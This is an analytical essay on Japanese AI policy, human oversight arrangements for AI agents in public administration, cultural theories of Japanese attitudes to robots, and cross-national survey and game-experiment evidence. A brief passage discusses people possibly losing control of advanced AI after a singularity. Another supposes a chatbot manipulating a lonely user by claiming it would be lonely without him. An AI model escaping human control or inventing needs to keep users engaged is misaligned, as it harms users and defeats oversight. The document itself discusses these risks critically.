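Human agency is the core of a broader idea, *ningenryoku* (人間力, roughly "human power"), which also covers creativity, critical thinking, judgement, adaptability and communication. The English translation of the first plan uses "human capabilities" for the term, and that of the second uses "people skills and humanness". To strengthen *ningenryoku*, the government plans more liberal arts education, time for learning offline, and research into AI's psychological effects.

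This is about educating people, but it has some consequences for models. A chatbot that always gives a finished answer could encourage shallow thinking, and one that first asks for the user's view might reduce it. But the same habit would frustrate a nurse who needs to check a dose. The components can also conflict. If a chatbot praises every idea a teenager has, it may raise the teenager's sense of self-worth for a while without improving their critical thinking.

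In the second plan, the Cabinet Office also promises to examine what form the 2019 principles should take in a society built around AI, and to keep exploring which judgements people should make themselves. The first plan only cited the principles as an ideal to realise. As recently as March 2026, the communications and economy ministries had restated the three values and said that they do not change despite significant technological evolution.

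The two positions are compatible if the government keeps the values and rewrites the principles. The Cabinet Office has not set a deadline or said what might change. The description of AI as a tool is an obvious candidate for revision, since the Cabinet Office now thinks AI is becoming more than that.

### Three arrangements in a town office

If AI can make decisions, somebody has to work out where people come in. In a footnote to the plan, the Cabinet Office defines three arrangements that are under discussion, without choosing between them:

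- **Human in the loop:** people take part directly as the AI carries out a task.
- **Human on the loop:** people design and monitor the whole process, and the AI carries out the tasks.
- **Human in the lead:** people control AI as a tool and keep the initiative in making decisions and creating value.

Suppose a town office receives 600 claims a month for a hardship benefit. An AI agent reads each claim, asks for missing documents, checks the tax records, applies the rules and drafts a decision. One claimant is a cleaner who lost half her hours in the spring. The tax records show only last year's income, so the agent drafts a refusal.

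With a human in the loop, an official has to approve or change every decision. At ten minutes a claim, that takes 100 hours a month, more than half of a full-time job. If the manager allows one minute a claim, it takes ten hours, and the official will mostly read the agent's summary and click "approve". This is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. The communications and economy ministries, in guidelines that also cover municipalities, suggest training people in AI's limitations and having them consider the grounds for a decision independently before approving it. In the cleaner's case, the official would look at her recent payslips as well as the agent's reasons.

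A member of the working group warned that people are starting to be included in AI-assisted decisions only to take responsibility for them. The Cabinet Office added that once AI becomes very accurate, people may be unable to check it, or a manager may believe the AI over an employee who questioned it. An official who can't realistically reject the AI's output is there to take the blame, and their approval doesn't help the cleaner.

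With a human on the loop, the agent decides most claims itself. Officials decide in advance which claims it must pass to a person, keep records of its reasons, watch the results and stop it when something goes wrong. Random checks would not be enough, because if the agent gets 12 of the month's 600 claims wrong and officials check 30, there is a 54% chance that they will find no mistakes. They would do better to check particular kinds of claim, such as those from people whose income has just changed. The cleaner depends on somebody having thought of cases like hers, or on reaching a person when she complains.

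Having a human in the lead is more about why the town uses the agent. Officials would decide what the benefit is for, what counts as hardship, and whether it is worse to refuse the cleaner or to pay someone who doesn't qualify. They might also use the agent to find people who qualify but have never claimed. They would have to know the rules well enough to overrule the agent, and preferably to manage without it for a week. But this arrangement doesn't settle who approves each claim, so the town would still need someone in or on the loop. It is also the easiest of the three arrangements for a town to say it has, and outsiders would find it the hardest to check.

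A mixed system seems best, in which the agent could approve simple claims under supervision and an official could decide every proposed refusal. A wrong refusal could leave the cleaner unable to pay her rent, while a wrong approval costs the town some money. If the agent proposed to refuse one claim in five, careful checks of 120 claims would take about 20 hours a month.

The government has not yet decided how a town should balance human oversight against automation. The ministries ask organisations to consider timely human intervention rather than letting AI decide alone, and to name a person responsible for accountability. In the first plan, the Cabinet Office promised that the basis for decisions would stay transparent when government uses AI. But in the second plan, it also wants local governments to automate procedures and move them fully online, because their resources are shrinking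 as the population falls. A town that needs AI because it is short of staff will find it hard to spare someone to check the AI properly. The promised rules on agents in public bodies will have to address this shortage.

### Does "collaborate" give AI any standing?

The government's goal is "a society where humans and AI collaborate". This could mean that AI has rights, duties or interests of its own that people have to take into account, or just that people and AI divide up the work.

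The second reading fits the evidence much better. The Japanese word, *kyōdō* (協働), means "working together". In the draft plan, the Cabinet Office also uses it for cooperation between universities, companies and government, and for robots that work with people. The plan gives AI no rights or legal duties and doesn't mention AI's interests. Under the plan, people should retain responsibility for decisions, and even the definition of "human in the lead" calls AI a tool.

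In the English summary, however, the Cabinet Office of Japan wants to "clarify responsibility between humans and AI", which could imply that AI might carry some of it. The matching item in the full plan is about allocating responsibility when the use of AI causes damage, with no suggestion that an AI system could owe compensation. Allocating responsibility may become harder later, because the government is also studying an "AI economic sphere" in which agents do business with one another, and someone will have to be bound by their deals.

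Some of the government's advisers also dislike the language of partnership. In April, the Cabinet Office recorded a considerable body of opinion that opposes recognising AI as a person and wants to regulate treating it like a human. Some people argue that treating AI as a companion or partner in itself damages *ningenryoku*. The Cabinet Office also recorded the observation that today's teenagers see AI as a buddy, lover or partner, yet fear it more than any other generation does. That claim is too sweeping to accept without survey data, but it explains why the group wanted research on the subject. The group's interim summary left AI personhood open for discussion.

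So the official role for AI is something like that of a very capable worker who has no rights and whose human colleagues are responsible for what it does. In 2017, Matsuo described AI quite differently, as a partner.

The human-centred view gives only partial guidance on the man in Osaka. Officials who value human agency would presumably want the chatbot to leave him better able to run his own life, so they would be glad if it asked about his sister. But people who share that goal could disagree about whether the chatbot should let him call it a friend.

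### How Japanese is the wording?

Much of this language is international. In June 2019, when Japan held the presidency, the G20 (2019) supported AI principles that included "augmenting human capabilities and enhancing creativity". The G20's members include the United States and the EU.

The three arrangements closely resemble a European set. In April 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI made "human agency and oversight" the first of its seven requirements for trustworthy AI. It distinguished between a human in the loop, on the loop and "in command", the last of which meant overseeing the system's overall activity and deciding when and how to use it. "In the lead" is a little more ambitious because it includes creating value, but a town office that satisfied one would have done most of what the other requires.

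The word "collaborate" isn't particular to Japanese AI policy either. In 2016 the US government made developing better methods for human-AI collaboration one of its seven strategies for federal AI research, and predicted that most AI systems would collaborate with people rather than replace them.

Japan's approach differs from those of the United States and the EU in emphasis and legal force. American officials used "collaboration" to describe a research problem, while the Japanese government uses it to describe the society it wants and has made "Collaborate with AI" one of the four pillars of its national strategy. The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, and requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. In Japan, a town has guidelines to consult, and the cleaner has whatever protection existing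 administrative law gives her.

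## Partner or tool: cultural explanations of Japanese attitudes to machines

The Japanese government treats AI as something like a very capable worker without rights, but many scholars and engineers think ordinary Japanese people see machines differently. Matsuo said in 2017 that Japanese culture tends to treat AI as a partner, an idea that was already decades old. According to Sabanovic (2014), Japan became known as the "Robot Kingdom" in the 1980s because it led the world in industrial robots and its people seemed unusually willing to accept robots as companions.

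Danit Gal, whose question Matsuo was answering, later gave the clearest version of the claim in *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics* (2019), which compared Japan, South Korea and China on a spectrum from tool to partner.

### Three conceptions of AI's role

A conception of AI's role is a view of what an AI system should be to people. "Tool" and "partner" mean little until someone says what each role permits and forbids. For a robot or chatbot, one way to define them is this:

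| Conception | What it permits | What it forbids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | People can use it, replace it or switch it off without owing it anything | It must not claim friendship, pursue aims of its own or come between people |
| Partner | It can take the initiative, disagree and have a lasting relationship with someone | People should not abuse it or discard it carelessly, and it must not exploit their trust |
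| Mixed | It can act like a partner in conversation, while the law treats it as property | It must not claim rights, and its maker can't use its personality to avoid responsibility |

A chatbot that was strictly a tool would not let the lonely man in Osaka call it a friend. A chatbot that was a partner could let him, but it would then owe him something, such as honesty when he was being unfair to his sister. A chatbot that was partly both might let him call it a friend and still tell him plainly, if he asked, that it was software.

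Gal put South Korea in the tool range. In *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, a research summary of Gal's chapter, Heath (2020) attributes this to a clear hierarchy of humans over machines. For example, a leading Korean technical university wrote in its 2018 code of ethics that AI should follow people's explicit and implicit intentions and, if several people are involved, those of whoever has the highest priority or the closest relationship.

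Attitudes in China are mixed. Official guidelines lean towards treating AI as a tool, but many users of the chatbot XiaoIce, which Microsoft modelled on a teenage girl, see it as a friend or love interest. Some Chinese researchers have proposed that AI should have privacy. Gal placed Japan in the partner range because of its academic thought, local practices and popular culture, but noted that its official principles were moving towards treating AI as a tool.

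These labels describe differences of emphasis. South Korean television dramas also show robots as friends, relatives and lovers, so in all three countries officials tend to treat robots as tools while popular culture explores the idea of robots as partners. Where someone places a country on the spectrum therefore depends heavily on the weight they give to cartoons relative to guidelines.

### From spirits to social robots

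The usual explanation for Japan's place has roughly this form:

1. Shinto and Buddhist thought draws no sharp line between living and non-living things.
2. Popular Japanese fiction shows robots as friends and protectors.
3. People who grow up with these ideas are more willing to treat a machine as a social partner.
4. So Japanese people accept machines as partners more readily than people elsewhere do.

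Supporters of cultural explanations usually start with animism, the belief that objects and natural phenomena have spirits, which they associate with Japan's Shinto tradition. In *‘Rinri’*, Kitano says that people first found spirits in the sun, mountains and trees, and later in everyday tools. In pre-modern Japan, people often marked a tool with its owner's name and the date of its first use, when they believed it gained its own spirit. Some people still take their cars to a shrine at New Year to pray against accidents. In December 2005 the company Tmsuk took its humanoid robot Kiyomori to a shrine to pray for robot safety and the success of the robot industry.

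Kitano thinks a robot's spirit is tied to its owner and that the robot has an identity only while the owner is using it, so it isn't an independent person. Kitano links this to *rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics. Its two characters together mean roughly the reasonable way to keep human relationships in order, and a robot gets its place in that order from the person it serves.

This partnership is much narrower than the one in science fiction, and it doesn't fit a chatbot well. The Osaka man may have talked to his chatbot for years, but millions of other people use the same model, and its maker can replace it overnight.

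In *The Buddha in the Robot*, the roboticist Masahiro Mori held that dogs, insects and even bacteria have buddha-nature, which in Buddhism is roughly the capacity for enlightenment, and that the machines he and his colleagues built must have it too. *Bridging East-West Differences in Ethics Guidance for AI and Robotics* (Jecker and Nakazawa, 2022) quotes a passage in which he says that people achieve harmony with machines by recognising in them the buddha-nature they have themselves. This view gives people something in common with robots, but also with bacteria, so it can't by itself explain why anyone would want a robot as a friend.

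Scholars call the extension of these ideas to modern technology "techno-animism". In *日本人とロボット*, a critical study of the theory, the philosopher Kureha (2021) found the word in a 1983 essay by Takuji Okuno and the idea in a 1973 lecture by Tadao Umesao. Umesao said that the gods had begun to live in buildings, machines and tools as well as in nature. His evidence included the New Year decorations people put on their cars and the rice cakes they offered to telephones and televisions.

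The premise about fiction rests mainly on two characters. Astro Boy, whom Osamu Tezuka created in 1951, is a robot boy with a nuclear engine who protects Japan from attack. Doraemon is a friendly robot cat who travels back in time to help a family. Jecker and Nakazawa contrast them with *R.U.R.*, the 1921 Czech play that introduced the word "robot", in which the robots set out to exterminate humanity, and with American films such as *The Terminator*. But the two traditions were never separate, since a Tokyo theatre staged *R.U.R.* in 1924 and the play influenced Tezuka. Western audiences also had friendly robots, such as R2-D2 in *Star Wars*.

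Jecker and Nakazawa extend the contrast to AI ethics, using a 2019 review of 84 ethics documents. Most of the documents included five values: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Jecker and Nakazawa associate these cautious values with the West, and Japan with less common, more hopeful ones such as doing good, trust, sustainability, dignity and solidarity. They propose combining the two sets so that fear of the worst case does not prevent people from benefiting from AI.

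The balance is sensible, but the national labels fit poorly. The Japanese government's own 2019 principles include most of the supposedly Western values.

### The Aibo memorials

Sony's robot dog Aibo is probably the best-known example of Japanese attachment to a machine. Sony launched it in 1999, and the first 5,000 for sale in Japan sold out in 20 minutes, according to White and Katsuno's *Toward an Affective Sense of Life*. After Sony dropped the line in 2006 and stopped repairing the dogs, a former employee, Nobuyuki Norimatsu, set up a repair company called A-FUN. Its staff perform "surgery" with parts from "organ donors".

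In the spring of 2018, A-FUN and a rural Buddhist temple held a memorial service for 109 Aibo robot dogs. White and Katsuno describe the robots on a three-tiered altar in front of about 50 people. The priest, Bungen Ōi, chanted from the Lotus Sutra to comfort the robots' spirits and release them from their mechanical bodies. He then read his own prayer, which mentions cybernetics and dynamite, and a small humanoid robot recited the closing sutra. Afterwards, A-FUN's staff, who outnumbered the owners, boxed up the dogs and took them away for parts.

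Much of this fits the animism explanation. People in Japan have held rites for worn-out sewing needles since at least the Edo period, which began in 1603, so Ōi had a tradition to adapt. He said in the prayer that there is no difference between animate and inanimate objects. Many owners felt that their Aibo had a personality, a spirit or a heart.

Other details fit less well. Ōi insisted that no other priest held a ceremony like his. The service also solved a business problem, because A-FUN needed spare parts from robot dogs that their owners found hard to give up. And Ōi said he had never really understood the teaching that everything has buddha-nature until Aibo made him feel it, whereas the usual explanation is that this belief leads people to accept robots.

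According to Gygi's *Robot Companions*, owners credited Aibo with a character but not with life itself, and found it an "enigmatic existence". Gygi draws on fieldwork by the anthropologist Akinori Kubo, who once saw an Aibo at an owners' meeting walk up to a paper screen and push its head through. Sony's developers would have blamed a sensor, but the owner blamed the dog's reckless character. Gygi argues that objects seem most alive when they resist us. Sony's engineers had wanted something like this, and replaced one of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics with a rule that Aibo could sometimes say nasty things to its owner.

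If unpredictable behaviour produces attachment, it should do so outside Japan too, and some evidence suggests that people elsewhere become attached to robots in the same way. Jecker and Nakazawa cite reports that American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave medals to bomb-disposal robots and held funerals for badly damaged ones. One soldier ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. Hsu, in *Robot Funerals Reflect Our Humanity*, likewise attributes the Aibo services to general human psychology as well as Japanese culture. Culture explains the use of sutras and incense in those services much better than it explains why the owners grieve. A fair test would compare owners of the same robot in several countries.

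Sony brought its robot dog Aibo back in 2018. On 25 June 2026 it announced that it would stop selling Aibo in Japan once stocks ran out, but would keep marketing it in the United States (*Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan*, The Straits Times, 2026). By late November Aibo had sold out and Sony no longer made it (*Sony’s dog robot offers companionship*, Altoona Mirror, 2026). Sony has not disclosed how many it sold, so the decision is weak evidence about Japanese demand.

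### Weak robots and symbiosis

Two Japanese researchers have proposed ways for people and machines to live together that don't depend on spirits at all.

Michio Okada, of Toyohashi University of Technology, builds "weak robots", which can't do their jobs unless someone helps. The best known is a rubbish bin on wheels that can't pick anything up. It wobbles towards people and bows when somebody puts litter in it. Another robot tells children a folk tale and forgets important words, which the children supply.

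Okada argues that a machine that does everything leaves people with nothing to do except complain when it fails, while a weak one gives them a part to play. This gives "partner" a fairly precise meaning, that neither side finishes the task alone. The idea suits low-stakes machines such as rubbish bins better than safety-critical ones such as heart monitors.

A chatbot could use the same idea well, by asking the Osaka man to explain his mother's recipe or say what his sister would advise, or badly, by telling him that it would be lonely without him. The bin prompts people to help with something they already want done, whereas the chatbot would be inventing a need to keep him talking. Kureha cites British robotics principles that warn against a similar abuse, in which a manufacturer claims that a robot has needs that its user must pay for.

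Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher who chairs a Japanese non-profit called the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, considers the opposite case, in which people are the weaker party. Yamakawa argues that people may be unable to control AI after the singularity, the point at which it becomes far more capable than they are, and should study now how humanity could still survive and live well. Yamakawa calls this research "post-singularity symbiosis". It involves working out what such systems might want, how people could steer them towards caring about human welfare, and how people might have to change.

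When two species live together to their mutual benefit, each gets something from the other, so the hardest question is what people would contribute to an advanced AI. It might need them at first, for example to maintain power stations, and later need nothing from them. Whether people still benefited would then depend on what the AI valued, which is the usual problem of alignment.

One could also object that planning for a loss of control makes it seem acceptable. Yamakawa can reply that anyone who takes the possibility seriously should prepare for it as well as try to prevent it. The proposal goes well beyond government policy, which assumes that people will stay in charge.

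Okada's idea of partnership between humans and machines comes from a theory of design, and Yamakawa's comes from a forecast about AI. Neither idea depends on believing that objects such as sewing needles have spirits, so people outside Japan could accept both.

### Do spirits make machines welcome?

Kureha mainly objects to the step from animism to friendliness. People can believe that an object has a soul without being friendly towards it. Someone who hits a television because the picture is bad, for example, is treating it as a living thing and attacking it. In Japanese folklore, old tools that acquire souls sometimes take revenge on people. Kureha finds some survey support for a distinctively Japanese tendency to attribute souls to objects, but not for a special friendliness towards robots.

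Kureha also doubts that Japan has the long tradition of harmony with nature that supposedly produced this friendliness. Historians have found that people in Japan cleared so much forest that treeless landscapes were widespread until modern times. The Edo government protected woodland for practical reasons. Even the traditional memorial services for whales came from fear of the animals rather than kindness.

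Gygi disputes the premise about religion more directly. Historians know very little about early Shinto, and the popular picture of it as a gentle nature religion owes a lot to Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s. Gygi calls techno-animism "a belief about belief", meaning it describes what academics think Japanese people think. Many Japanese factories held consecration ceremonies for robots in the early 1980s, but stopped as robots became common. If workers had sincerely believed in the robots' spirits, the ceremonies should have increased with the number of robots.

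Some people in Gygi's examples like robots because there is nobody inside them. At one event, a disabled visitor wept with joy because the android ASUNA kept looking at them and, unlike a person, could not be secretly judging them. The Osaka man might confide in a chatbot for the same reason. If so, a chatbot that talked about its own feelings could spoil what he values in it.

Defenders of the cultural explanation could drop the appeal to ancient religion and keep much of the rest. White and Katsuno treat the sense that a robot is alive as a capacity that people develop through play, ritual and clever engineering. Culture still matters on this view, because people would get more practice in a country with more friendly robots, robot stories and ceremonies. But the capacity would not be uniquely Japanese, and it could grow or fade within a generation.

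### Who promotes the friendly robot

The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson questions whether Japan's enthusiasm for robots arose on its own. She has written at length about Innovation 25, a 2007 government plan in which robots would help revive the traditional family. Jecker and Nakazawa note that companies have also drawn on Astro Boy. Toyota modelled a companion robot on the character, and Honda promoted rentals of its robot ASIMO on the character's birthday.

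Robertson argues that such projects often carry conservative ideas about gender and nationality. Kureha recounts that some Japanese roboticists cut off Robertson's questions about women's work by calling them Western thinking. The city of Nanto gave the robot seal Paro a family register listing its Japanese developer as its father, although long-term foreign residents can't have one unless they become citizens. Robertson also links Japan's reluctance to admit foreign workers to the plan to fill jobs with familiar robots.

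None of this refutes the premise about religion. Gygi notes that Robertson accepted it and repeatedly used Shinto to explain the acceptance of robots. Defenders of the premise can reply that promotion works best when people already like the product, so companies would choose a popular cartoon hero. But Robertson's argument is a good reason to be careful with claims about national character from people who build or fund robots. The roboticist Takanishi, whose laboratory helped develop Kiyomori, is one of several who use religion and manga to explain Japanese robotics.

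James Wright's *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) examines whether people accept robots as partners in daily life. Wright spent months in a Japanese care home where staff were trying out three robots. The staff soon stopped using Hug, a lifting machine, because wheeling it from room to room took too long. The humanoid Pepper led exercise sessions, but a carer had to stand beside it and repeat its instructions. One resident became so attached to Paro, a robotic seal, that she refused to eat or go to bed without it. The robots created more work for the staff overall.

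These robots also needed human help, but not in the way Okada intended, because the carers were already short of time. Wright's evidence comes from one care home and from robots much less capable than current AI. It counts strongly against the policy of using robots to relieve carers, but less strongly against the claim that some people enjoy a robot's company. The woman who wouldn't eat without Paro had plainly accepted it as more than a tool, but she benefited little.

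### The charge of exoticism

Foreigners have often treated Japanese affection for robots as a mystery. *Robot Double*, a study of Hiroshi Ishiguro's androids, cites a 2005 *Economist* article, "Better than People", as an example. The MIT Press Reader's *What America Could Learn From Asia’s Robot Revolution* claims more broadly that Asians tend to embrace robots and Americans tend to distrust them. Its examples include a study in which 92% of Koreans wanted robots to have social roles, although Gal puts South Korea in the tool range.

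Gygi notes that foreign commentators compared the Japanese to industrial robots in the 1980s and described them as friendly animists about thirty years later. Both descriptions make Japanese people seem stranger than they are. Writers also explain funerals for robots differently depending on the nationality of the people holding them. When American soldiers held them, one writer said that people are "hard wired that way", but when Japanese owners did, writers cited ancient religion.

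Umesao, Okuno, Mori and Kitano are all Japanese, so foreigners did not invent the idea of Japanese harmony with nature and machines. But people can be wrong about their own country, especially when the idea is flattering. Kureha thinks this harmony is largely an image that Japanese people have made for themselves.

A better reply is to make the claim modest and specific enough to test. Kitano says that Japan is not a uniform culture, and Jecker and Nakazawa use "Japanese" only for traits that are widespread in Japan, without claiming that everyone there has them or that nobody elsewhere does. For example, the claim could be that Japanese users of a chatbot call it a friend more often than American users of the same chatbot, or are more upset when its maker replaces it.

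## Evidence: how far Japanese attitudes and conduct towards AI differ

Researchers could fairly easily test a claim about what users call their chatbot, but they have mostly asked broader questions about robots in general or AI in daily life. Their results seem to contradict one another, partly because they have measured four different things.

| What researchers measure | Typical question or test | What the answer tells us |
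| --- | --- | --- |
| General optimism | Does the spread of AI excite or worry you? | Whether people welcome the technology |
| Seeing a mind in the machine | Can a robot feel pain? | Whether people think there is anyone there to befriend or wrong |
| Willingness to relate to it | Would you enjoy talking to a chatbot? | Whether people would accept it as company |
| Conduct towards it | Will you cheat it for money? | How people treat it when fairness costs them something |

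The claim that people in Japan treat AI as a partner needs evidence about whether they are willing to form relationships with it and how they behave towards it. Optimism about AI is nearly irrelevant, because people can be just as optimistic about a good tool. Believing that a machine has a mind might explain why people befriend it or treat it fairly, but doesn't show that they do, since someone who thinks a chatbot has feelings may find that unsettling.

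### Calm about AI and slow to use it

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked adults in 25 countries how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*). It interviewed a nationally representative sample in Japan by phone in early 2025.

| Country | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
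| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% |
| Median of 25 countries | 34% | 42% | 16% |

Japanese respondents were less worried about AI than Americans, but their answers were almost identical to those of Germans, who aren't known for enthusiasm about robots. The share of Japanese respondents who were mainly excited was exactly the median among the countries polled. Japan seems unusual when compared only with the United States because Americans were among the most worried people in the poll.

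Yet people in Japan have been slower to use generative AI than Americans or Germans, according to the communications ministry's surveys. People can be fairly relaxed about a technology and still not use it because they don't need it. A retired carpenter, for example, may not object to chatbots but have no questions to ask one. People who rarely use AI also have fewer bad experiences with it.

Japan's calm about AI is unlikely to come from ignorance, since 53% of Japanese adults had heard or read a lot about AI, the highest share in the poll. Job security may be part of the explanation. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, noted that Japanese companies that brought in robots retrained their workers, while American companies more often dismissed theirs. They were writing about factory robots, so it is only a guess that this difference still affects how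 people feel about AI.

### How answering habits distort comparisons

Comparisons between countries also depend on response styles, habits of answering that have little to do with the question. Some people prefer the middle option, some prefer the extremes, and some agree with almost any statement. If one of these habits is more common in one country than in another, a poll can show a difference of opinion that doesn't exist.

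Suppose that in each of two countries 40% of people lean towards concern about AI, 20% lean towards excitement and 40% are evenly balanced. Everyone in the first country reports their actual view, but in the second, a quarter of the people who lean either way choose the middle answer out of caution. The second country's results will be 30% concerned, 55% balanced and 15% excited, which is very close to what Pew found in Japan. The share of people who report concern will be ten points lower in the second country than in the first, although people in both feel the same.

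A habit like this could explain some of the gap between Japan and the United States, but probably not all of it. A preference for the middle answer should shrink both of the other groups, but Japan had fewer concerned people than the United States and slightly more excited ones.

The size of the gap also depends on how one counts the middle answers. The share of Americans who are worried is 22 points higher than the Japanese share if only people who are more concerned than excited count, but only five points higher (88% to 83%) if those who are equally concerned and excited count too. This helps to explain how the Cabinet Office could justify the AI Promotion Act by saying that many citizens are uneasy about AI, even though they look relaxed in an international poll.

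MacDorman and colleagues point out a further problem with questions about robots. Japanese people see their country as robot-friendly, so someone with no firm opinion may just repeat the popular view. In earlier interviews, Japanese researchers had often cited Shinto animism to explain why Japan accepts robots, but none of them admitted to believing in it. Psychologists have tried to avoid this problem by timing people's reactions or by putting money at stake.

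### Robot mania and reaction times

The older surveys concern robots, and they did a lot to weaken the stereotype. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, gave 467 people from seven countries the Negative Attitude towards Robots Scale. People rate 14 statements from 1 to 5, and the researchers average the ratings under three headings. These are the averages for four of the countries, with higher numbers meaning more negative attitudes:

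| Country | Participants | Interacting with robots | Robots' influence on society | Robots and emotions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 135 | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| United States | 59 | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| Germany | 109 | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 44 | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |

Japanese participants were a little more negative than Americans in every category, but none of these differences was statistically significant. They were clearly more positive than German and Chinese participants about interacting with robots, and more negative than Germans about robots and emotions.

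Bartneck and colleagues concluded that the Japanese were particularly concerned about the emotional side of dealing with robots. Their figures support only a weak version of this, since Japan differed significantly only from Germany on that measure. The sample was also unusual, because 81 of the 135 Japanese participants came from online communities for Aibo fans and the rest came from universities and institutes.

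MacDorman and colleagues compared 479 academics at Indiana University with 237 at Osaka University. They asked for opinions and also used the implicit association test, in which people sort pictures and words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. In one round, robots share a key with pleasant words and humans with unpleasant ones, and in another the pairings are reversed. People are usually faster when the things that share a key already go together in their minds. The score is the difference between a person's average times in the two rounds, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of their times. A score of 0 means no preference, and about 0.35 in either direction means a moderate one.

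When asked directly, the Japanese academics seemed slightly fonder of robots than the Americans did. Among men, the average warmth towards robots was 0.94 in Japan and 0.42 in the United States, on an 11-point scale. Both groups preferred people to robots, but the Americans' preference was stronger by about half a point on a seven-point scale. On the test with pleasant words, however, Japanese and American men both scored 0.40, moderately in favour of humans. In a second test, both groups associated weapons more with robots than with people, and the Americans did so slightly more strongly (0.23 against 0.15).

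These results show little sign of robot mania, but they come from one university in each country, and 95% of the Japanese academics were men. MacDorman and colleagues also warn against treating reaction times as a measure of what people really believe, because people can pick up an association from films without agreeing with it.

*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana et al., 2023) found a similar pattern when comparing Japan with the Netherlands. In two online experiments with 320 people in total, nationality explained only about 2% of the variation in overall attitudes on the same 14-statement scale. Dutch participants were more negative about robots and emotions in the first experiment, and about interacting with robots in the second, by 2.5 points on a scale from 6 to 30. That second gap is sizeable, but a stable cultural difference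 should have appeared on the same topic both times. Reaction times showed a preference for humans in both countries, with no significant difference between the countries.

In the Dutch sample, people who expressed more negative attitudes towards robots also tended to favour humans more in the timed test, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.31. In the Japanese sample, the correlations were close to zero. Japanese participants may have described themselves as friendlier to robots than they felt. They may also have been imagining different robots from the ones in the test, as Diana and colleagues also suggest. The Japanese results need extra caution because the researchers excluded 210 of their 389 Japanese recruits for incomplete data.

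### Talking to chatbots in China and Japan

Opinions about robot dogs may not carry over to chatbots. *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* (Setionago, 2025) describes a study by Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine, who asked people how much they would enjoy a conversation with a chatbot and how they would feel if someone else formed a social connection with one. The second question is especially useful here because it comes close to measuring what people think AI's proper role is. Someone who finds chatbots dull might still see nothing wrong with a neighbour befriending one.

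The first study surveyed 675 students of East Asian and European descent at university in Canada. It is limited evidence about Japan because it grouped students of different East Asian backgrounds together and all of them lived in Canada. But East Asian students born abroad expected to enjoy the conversation more than those born in Canada, which suggests that upbringing matters more than ancestry.

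The second study covered 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States. Chinese and Japanese participants were both more positive than Americans about people talking to chatbots. Chinese participants were the most inclined to attribute human qualities to technology, followed by the Japanese and then the Americans. Using the Chinese results as a guide to Japan would therefore overstate how readily Japanese people do this.

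Folk, Wu and Heine connected these scores with the animist roots of Eastern religions. If animism were the main reason, one might have expected Japan, the usual example in such explanations, to score higher than China. They also considered exposure to technology, but it did not fully explain the differences in attitude.

This is the most relevant survey evidence on willingness to relate to a chatbot, and it supports the idea that Japan differs from the United States. Setionago gives the direction of the differences but not their size, so they could be small. The participants only imagined a conversation, and people who expect to enjoy one may stop soon after starting.

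### Cheating a machine for 60 yen

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) studied what people do when they can gain money at a machine's expense. People usually cooperate less with AI than with other humans. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) describes this "machine penalty" as a consistent finding, but most of the experiments had been done in Western countries.

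Karpus and colleagues drew mixed expectations about Japan from earlier research. They cite one study in which more people in Japan than in the United States believed that robots can have emotions, and a review of 50 studies in which people in Japan and South Korea viewed robots less positively than people in Western countries did.

Researchers recruited 600 people through a Japanese online labour market in the summer of 2021 and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier experiment. Each person played one round of one game for real money and knew whether the other player was a human or an AI.

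The clearest results come from the Trust game, which works like this:

1. The first player can stop the game at once, and both players get 30 points.
2. Alternatively, the first player can take a risk and let the second player decide the outcome.
3. The second player can then choose 70 points for each of them, or 100 points for themselves and nothing for the first player.

If the AI moves first and takes the risk of cooperating, a Japanese participant can share fairly and earn 140 yen, or leave the AI with nothing and earn 200 yen, at two yen a point. Because the AI has already cooperated, the participant can't justify exploiting it for an extra 60 yen as self-defence. Some people also exploit other humans in this game, so Karpus and colleagues examined whether people exploited a cooperative AI more often than a cooperative human.

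| Second players who shared fairly | With a human | With an AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 66% | 56% |
| United States | 75% | 34% |

Americans exploited the AI 66% of the time and humans 25% of the time. In Japan the figures were 44% and 34%. The odds of sharing fairly with the AI were about 2.5 times as high in Japan as in the United States. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 4.9, so it is fairly clear that the odds were higher in Japan, but uncertain by how much.

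The other game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time and each can gain by betraying a partner who cooperates. In Japan, 41% cooperated with a human and 42% with an AI, compared with 49% and 36% in the United States. These results are weaker evidence about exploitation, because a person who refuses to cooperate may simply fear betrayal. Among people who expected the other player to cooperate, the gap between cooperation with humans and with AI did not differ significantly between the two countries.

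The researchers then asked players how they felt, on a scale from 0 to 6. People who had exploited an AI reported an average guilt of 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had exploited a human averaged 1.5. The gap between countries could have arisen because Japanese and American players use rating scales differently, so Karpus and colleagues checked the answers of players who had cooperated with each other. Among them, the Japanese chose extreme answers as readily as the Americans. This makes the guilt ratings more credible, although some Japanese players may still have reported guilt because they thought it was proper. The players' choices are better evidence, since acting fairly cost them money.

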